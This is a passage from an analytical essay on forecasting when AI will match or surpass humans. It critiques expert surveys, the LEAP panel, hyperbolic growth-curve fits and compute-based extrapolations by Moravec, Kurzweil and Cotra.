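Finally, they average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves for each future year. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, and the mean of their curves reached 50% in 2047.

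Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The choice of curve matters most for people who expect a long wait. Suppose someone gives a 6% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. One gamma curve passes within a percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after about 120 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice, can fit about as closely but reach 50% only after about 160 years. The respondent gave no forecast beyond 50 years, so the 40-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

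This problem probably affects FAOL much more than HLMI. When AI Impacts asked for probabilities by fixed years, the last year was usually 50 years away, but the combined median for FAOL in 2023 was 93 years away. Many of these respondents must have given FAOL less than a 50% chance by the last year, so their median dates came from extrapolating the fitted curve. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, even for a respondent who thinks machines may never do every job.

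Other ways of averaging the forecasts can give quite different results. Suppose that three people each assign a constant yearly chance to HLMI arriving, given that it hasn't already, and that their medians are 10, 20 and 150 years away. The mean of their cumulative probability curves reaches 50% after about 25 years, while the middle person's median is 20 years and the average of the three medians is 60 years. All three figures are reasonable summaries of the group's views, and a newspaper could report any of them as the experts' forecast.

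The published results contain a similar discrepancy. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116, but the averaged curve gives 2136. Some of this gap may arise because the curve also includes respondents who gave probabilities instead of years. Even for HLMI, Zhang and colleagues report a 2016 survey result of 2058, while AI Impacts reports 2061, presumably because they processed the answers differently.

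Averaging also hides disagreement. The mean is 10% if ten people all give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, or if one is sure that it will and the other nine are sure that it won't. In fact the respondents disagreed widely. Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the one for 2022 only because more people took part, so the narrowing is not evidence that researchers were coming to agree. The band measures how well the survey captured researchers' average opinion, and gives very little information about when HLMI will arrive.

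### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of its timing questions to test whether the wording affected the answers. In 2023, respondents who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for given years put it in 2057, 34 years away. Because assignment was random, the difference suggests that the question's form doubled the predicted wait. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed an effect in the same direction.

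The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large, at 69 years. Slow adoption can't account for it, because neither definition requires anyone to use the machines. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left. Yet in all three surveys the FAOL date came more than sixty years after the HLMI date.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts are 69 years apart, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference looks more important. Someone who has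 just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who is thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The instruction about disruption could explain the gap only if respondents thought a very long interruption of science was likely.

This doesn't show which answer is better. The FAOL respondents had thought about concrete cases, which often improves a forecast, but the example they had just imagined may have influenced them too much. The FAOL dates also depend more on the fitted curves.

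AI Impacts also used a third method, which doesn't ask researchers for a date. It asked them how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty to cover the rest at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL, even though the method ignores any acceleration and most respondents thought that progress had sped up during their careers. But each answer concerns human-level performance in only one research area, and "a third of the way to human level" is a guess on an undefined scale.

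Someone who had worked out a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would presumably give about the same date however the question was worded. Since the typical answers differ by a factor of two, many respondents probably came up with a date only when the survey asked for one. Consistent with this, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 37 years to HLMI as its main result and noted that this figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Averaging the two 2023 curves would give a median between 2047 and 2116, depending on the weight given to each. Reporting 2047 as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to surpass people is therefore misleading without mentioning that a very similar question gave 2116.

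### The case for asking anyway

The surveys can measure changes in opinion even if they can't establish the right date. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same, so any bias from the wording should be similar each time. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is less than the 17-year difference between the two forms of the question, but both surveys used both forms. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, at 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 answer of 37. Researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, though not necessarily for good reasons.

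The sample is also better than critics often suppose. *FAQ*, Grace's reply to objections about the methodology, explains that in 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. About 15% took part. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict around 10% for a mailing of this size, and a similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The invitation said only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants $50, so that people with strong opinions wouldn't be the only ones to respond. Ninety-five percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

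AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date slightly earlier. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much.

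It is harder to check whether people stayed away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected in particular to those in which respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would miss some of the people who expect HLMI latest. Grace estimates from a very small informal poll that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents, which would have only a small effect. This evidence is weak, but the survey's critics don't seem to have better evidence of a large bias.

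It is also unclear whether researchers who publish at conferences are the right people to survey. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself, and most expected it to progress from assisting AI developers to developing AI autonomously. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their careers, and often their finances, also depend on fast progress. The average result of a survey covering both groups therefore depends on how many people it reaches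 from each.

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were similarly uncertain about what would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, where the argument is that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median respondent put the chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The chance of AI vastly better than people at all professions was put at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A typical respondent therefore thought it quite possible that AI would outperform people at everything but still not be far ahead thirty years later.

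Grace argues for using the surveys because every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future. Without a trustworthy model, she would rather have the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. Individual researchers gave such different answers that, as she says, most of them must be quite wrong, though their average might still be good. Her argument seems right, but it supports consulting the surveys only when there is nothing better, and gives no reason to prefer them to a measured trend that leads to a different date.

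### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the AI Impacts respondents answered once, in about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve forecasts, instead surveys the same group of experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025. The experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

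According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers. Because the same people return, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. The AI Impacts surveys mostly can't separate changes of mind from changes in who replied.

*Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, initially misreported experts' forecasts of AI progress by 2030. It said the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. After a reader pointed out the error, the institute agreed and changed its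 summary to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The two statements can differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. This forecaster answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will judge progress to have been rapid. Another forecaster might also answer 23%, but because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does. We can't tell from the average answer how many panellists reasoned in each way.

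Wave 8 of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked panellists directly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they would expect this, assuming that it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

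The median expert gave an 80% probability and a year of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

It would be wrong to say that the experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. That year is a median only among the futures in which the panel recognises AGI before 2100, and the experts put a 20% chance on the other futures. To get the overall probability for a given year, we have to multiply the conditional probability by 0.8. The institute also published the years by which experts saw a 25% and a 75% chance, which gives the following:

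| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional chance is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if it rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls in 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. The same calculation for the superforecasters would give the mid-2050s, if their answers have a similar spread.

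The unconditional date makes LEAP's experts look more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents of 2023, who put HLMI at 2047. This is strange, because in most respects LEAP's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI. It needs no physical skills, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it can cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to cost less than a person. LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of fast progress. Part of the difference may be due to the requirement that most of the panel agree, since agreement could come some time after the system itself. Other possible reasons are that the panel includes economists and policy researchers and that its members think about their answers for longer. The FAOL results suggest that the AI Impacts respondents might also have given later dates if they had gone through the occupations one by one. Sarma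 and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than either group.

LEAP's definition isn't entirely settled either. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The HLMI and FAOL results suggest that this difference in wording could affect forecasts.

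In the same wave, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach level 9 or 10. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table, although the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. If the comparison holds, some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without first outperforming strong professionals in every desk job, so they could give a late date for AGI and still expect enormous changes by 2040.

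The panel's expectations are rising slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered this question both in mid-2025 and in Wave 8, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their answer by one level or less. Events may be moving faster than these expectations, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

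## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

Surveys and expert panels base their dates on what people believe, but a few authors have instead derived a date from the shape of a curve. They take a long historical series, usually world population or economic output, and fit a formula that becomes infinite in a particular year. This kind of forecast does not need a threshold for surpassing humans, because a quantity that grows to infinity passes every threshold on the way. But nobody expects the quantity to become infinite, so the authors also have to say what will happen instead.

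### The mathematics

Exponential growth has no such year. A quantity that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years and eventually passes any number, but it is finite on every date, and no date stands out. To get a singular date, the growth rate itself has to rise as the quantity x gets larger:

dx/dt = k · x^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of k · x^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, a larger x grows faster. To find out when x becomes infinite, collect the x terms on one side and integrate from the starting value x₀ at time t₀:

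(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = k · (t − t₀)

As x grows without limit, x^(−ε) shrinks to zero, so the left side can never exceed x₀^(−ε)/ε. The right side reaches that value at

t* = t₀ + 1 / (ε · k · x₀^ε)

Since k · x₀^ε is the starting growth rate, the wait is one divided by the product of ε and that rate. Suppose x is 100 and growing at 2% a year, and ε is 1 (which makes k 0.0002). The wait is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. The quantity reaches 200 after 25 years, 400 after 37.5 and 800 after 43.75, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Exponential growth at 2% would bring it to only about 272 after 50 years. With an ε of 0.5 the wait is 100 years, and with an ε of 0.1 it is 500. Any positive ε therefore gives a date, but the date depends heavily on ε, which the forecaster has to estimate.

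Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. Sandberg's review describes two equations that Moravec explored. In one, the growth rate is 1 + log x, and x stays finite at all times, as it does in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In the other, the rate is 1 + (log x)², and x becomes infinite in a finite time. With noisy data from a limited range of x, it would be easy to mistake one for the other.

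### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, as fruit flies do in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another, and fitted a curve:

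N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to an ε of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the original paper was serious in claiming that the formula was stable. It argued that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

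The paper contributed to an argument about birth control. Its authors thought technology would keep feeding everyone, and that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted families to have just over two children on average. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless presented von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race".

The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The table compares the formula with the actual population. The actual figures for 1960, 1974 and 1987 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), a later attempt at the same kind of forecast.

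| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

The margin of error doesn't rescue the formula. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, it would give about 15 billion people for 2020.

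The world's population stayed ahead of the formula for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. But its growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The growth rate in the formula, 0.99/(2026.87 − t), kept rising and overtook the real one in about the mid-1970s. The population then took roughly twenty years to lose its lead, so checking only its size would not have shown during that time that the formula no longer described how it grew.

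The growth rate fell because women had fewer children. Roodman's paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) cites United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. It also reports the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In von Foerster's account, more people brought better technology, which in turn brought more people, but this second effect stopped even as technology kept improving.

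### Fits to share prices and world output

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to world population, world output and several stock-market indices, some going back to the eighteenth or nineteenth century. All had grown faster than exponentially, but a simple hyperbolic curve could not determine the date well, so they added oscillations that get quicker as the date approaches. They had previously reported this pattern in the run-up to stock-market crashes. With the oscillations, the fit to population gave a date of about 2056 and the fit to the Dow Jones index gave 2053. Their overall estimate was 2052, plus or minus ten years.

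The agreement between population and share prices is less impressive than it looks. Adding oscillations to the formula cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size, but the formula then had seven adjustable numbers to fit only 18 data points. Three almost equally close fits to the Dow gave dates of 2046, 2053 and 2067. The best fit also predicted that the Dow would reach 100,000 in 2026, a forecast that Johansen and Sornette advised readers to take with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow closed at 50,935 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

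Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and finite size round it off, and that the slowdown was a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. This may be true, but then faster growth before 1970 and slower growth after it both count as support, and it's hard to see what population figures could have counted against the theory.

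David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt. He estimated the world's annual output from 10,000 BCE, when it was $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve through such data, but Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention changes the path of output from then on. The model can produce many alternative histories, and he hoped that in some of them output would never become infinite.

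In David Roodman's model, the fitted value of ε was 0.55, and the chance that output never becomes infinite, starting from 2019, was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median year for output to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. These figures assume that the model's form is correct, so the range covers much less than the full uncertainty. The model also makes a prediction that could come true. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* reports that it gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% or less in standard extrapolations.

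Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above almost the whole range the model predicted, and output since 1990 has been well below its predictions. If the model were right, these errors would be scattered at random. Ignoring the random shocks, the formula for the wait implies that output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, given an ε of 0.55 and a date of 2047. Output had actually grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000, enough to double it. Starting from that rate, the same formula gives a date of about 2069.

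A correct hyperbola should give roughly the same date whenever someone fits it. These did not:

| Series | Data end in | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population (Johansen and Sornette) | 1970 | 2034 |
| | 1980 | 2043 |
| | 1990 | 2043 |
| | 1998 | 2056 |
| | Late 1999 | 2062 |
| World output (Roodman) | 2000 | 2031 |
| | 2019 | 2047 |

Adding thirty years of population data made the predicted date 28 years later, and adding nineteen years of output data made it 16 years later. Fitting a hyperbola to growth that has stopped accelerating has this effect. The time remaining until the predicted date depends on ε and the current growth rate, so if neither changes, the date moves about a year later every year.

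Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity either. He thinks it shows that the economy is unstable over the long run and that growth could speed up enormously or collapse. In one of his simulations, where growth uses up natural resources, output explodes and then crashes to nothing. If the old pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion and considers AI its most plausible cause. He doesn't know whether most of the history of technological progress is behind us or ahead of us.

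### Hyperbolas fitted to AI

In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen tried the method on AI in a half-joking post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

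When he fitted a single date to all five series, the best fit was always the latest date he allowed. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the distant future is almost straight over a few years, and straight lines fitted most of the series well. He then checked each series separately for a date that fitted better than those before and after it. Only the count of papers had one, a Tuesday in 2034. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, he corrected them, but the date did not change because it had never depended on MMLU.

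Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about excitement is plausible, though researchers may also have just started using the word "emergent" more often. The claim about machines doesn't follow from his data. A test score can't exceed 100%, so MMLU scores could never have headed for infinity, however fast models improved. He also took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar series before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two points, which any such curve fits perfectly. The exercise shows how easy it is to find a singularity somewhere when looking for one, but it provides very little evidence about how fast AI is improving.

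### A past feedback and its future

The best argument for taking hyperbolic growth seriously is that economists have a good explanation for it. Everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a plough. In Roodman's example, labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1. If reinvestment doubles the four inputs, output quadruples, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles it and doubling technology doubles it again. There is then four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. Growth has sped up without anyone assuming that it would. Economists get steady growth in standard models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever society spends on it.

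A reader commenting on *Modeling the human trajectory* objected that assuming growth is proportional to innovation, and innovation to population, already assumes the explosion. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but Roodman estimated ε from the data, and the estimate could have been zero. Some evidence besides the fit comes from the economist Michael Kremer, whose work Johansen and Sornette describe. He pointed out that if more people produce more ideas, regions cut off from one another should have advanced at different speeds. They did, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, and Australia and Tasmania further behind. Four regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in much besides population.

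Poor ancient data are an obvious weakness. Historians of population have often copied or adjusted one another's figures, so the published estimates contain much less information than their number suggests. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had to guess output per person from population, so his early output figures largely derive from population figures. However, when he raised or lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, which is greatest for the oldest, the median year only moved to 2043 or 2050. The date depends less on errors about the distant past than on whether growth since 1960 is a pause or a permanent change, which can't be determined from the older data.

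Other curves also fit the population data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about von Foerster's formula, gets a reasonable match by moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing the exponent. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets another by adding a limit on resources, although growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, not because resources ran short. A curve can therefore fit well even if it assumes the wrong cause. The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential phases, for hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Sandberg reports that this fitted better than a hyperbola. Output never becomes infinite on Hanson's curve, but a fourth phase could begin this century, with a doubling time that Hanson expected to be measured in days. Growth could therefore speed up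 again even if the hyperbola is wrong, but the date when output becomes infinite depends on the hyperbola. Hanson's date for the next phase is based on only two earlier transitions.

The curves are good evidence that for thousands of years more people and more output led to faster growth, but weak evidence that this will continue, because richer societies no longer have more children. AI could replace population growth in this feedback loop if money could buy machines that do the work of researchers, and Sandberg found that growth models generally predict extremely fast growth once minds can be copied cheaply. But the population and output figures up to 2019 come from a time when nobody could buy such machines, so we can't use them to predict when anyone will be able to.

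## Extrapolating computing power

Computing power is a more direct basis for extrapolation than population or economic output because every AI system runs on it. A forecaster estimates how many operations a second a human brain performs, projects how fast the price of computing will fall, and calculates when a computer as fast as a brain will be cheap enough to buy. Brain speed gives the forecast a threshold, which most trend forecasts lack. The threshold is uncertain because neurons don't execute countable instructions, and a computer that fast would still need software.

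### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the whole brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

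Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer about a thirtieth as fast as his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars for work that millions of people could do, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough speed. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, $1,000 would buy enough speed in the 2020s.

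He had given earlier dates before. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| When he made the estimate | Brain's speed (operations a second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About twenty years later |
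| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

Moravec postponed his forecast date by about forty years, mostly because he stopped assuming that anyone would pay for an expensive machine. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds ten years, and cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32. Adding both to 1984 gives 2026. The forecast therefore moved because Moravec changed the threshold, while the cost trend had held up well.

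Moravec also had to argue that hardware was limiting AI. John McCarthy, who supervised his research, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas. Moravec pointed to thirty years of work on robot vision. A million instructions a second were enough to track a white line, 100 million to follow a road, and a billion to build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, and robots began to drive long distances soon after computers got faster in the 1990s. This is good evidence that slow computers had held robots back, but it doesn't show how soon the software for general intelligence would follow the hardware.

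### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil compared machines with all of humanity instead of with one brain. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, up from a little over $10¹¹. This is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will perform at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second.
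3. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and all living people together about 10²⁶.
4. In the early 2030s, one year's new machines will therefore match the whole of humanity. Kurzweil did not think this profound enough to count as the singularity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. One year's new machines will then perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains, and this is the singularity.

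The date depends on computing getting cheaper at an ever faster rate. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, the speed that $1,000 buys must double thirty times in about 13 years, or once every five months. Starting from Kurzweil's upper estimate for the early 2030s, which is a thousand times higher than 10¹⁷, would still require twenty doublings, or one every eight months. At one doubling a year, Moravec's figure for the late 1990s, thirty doublings starting in 2032 would take until 2062.

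Some measurements did show this kind of acceleration. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's study of how much information the world's machines could process. That capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. Extending this trend also gives about 10³⁵ operations a second by the mid-2040s.

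The price of computing then fell much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023, but the data in his later book show about a hundredth of that. Letters from Prometheus expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. With the trillion dollars a year that Kurzweil assumed, the likelier figures would give each year's new machines a total of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations a second. That is less than humanity's 10²⁶, which he expected a year's new machines to reach in the early 2030s.

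The 2023 figure is close to Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴, so the cheap hardware he was waiting for arrived on time. Yet no $1,000 machine can do everything a person can. Kurzweil expected software to keep up because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, which would let engineers copy the brain's methods. AI Impacts points out that he never used this trend to estimate when the software would be ready. Brain scans contributed little to the language models that now lead the field. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of data, which takes far more computation than answering a single question. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil estimated how much computation a machine would need for learning.

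### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a project could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured the computation needed for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train.

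Cotra used the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The question has no single answer, so she used six, called biological anchors. The research group Epoch AI summarises them, with the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain performs between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
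| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model needs if it has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
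| Evolution | All nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra treats natural selection as a search that found the human brain. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm on average. Her calculation for the lifetime anchor first gave about 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised it partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because the lower figure implied that a program like AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of already being transformative.

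The three neural-network anchors assume a model that uses as much computation as the brain to process what a person takes in during one second. They differ in the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to manage long projects. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median by a factor of about 300, and Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

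She then forecast how much computing power a project could afford. She assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed, up to some limit, and that the price of a FLOP would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. Multiplying the physical FLOP by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. For example, if algorithms become a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, then 10²⁶ physical FLOP are equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

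The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra estimates that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so this much computation would have cost about 4,000 times the world's annual output. If the price of a FLOP and the number of FLOP needed both halve every two and a half years, the total cost halves every 15 months and falls a millionfold by 2045, to about $290 billion. A project could just afford that, since it is roughly 1% of American annual output today.

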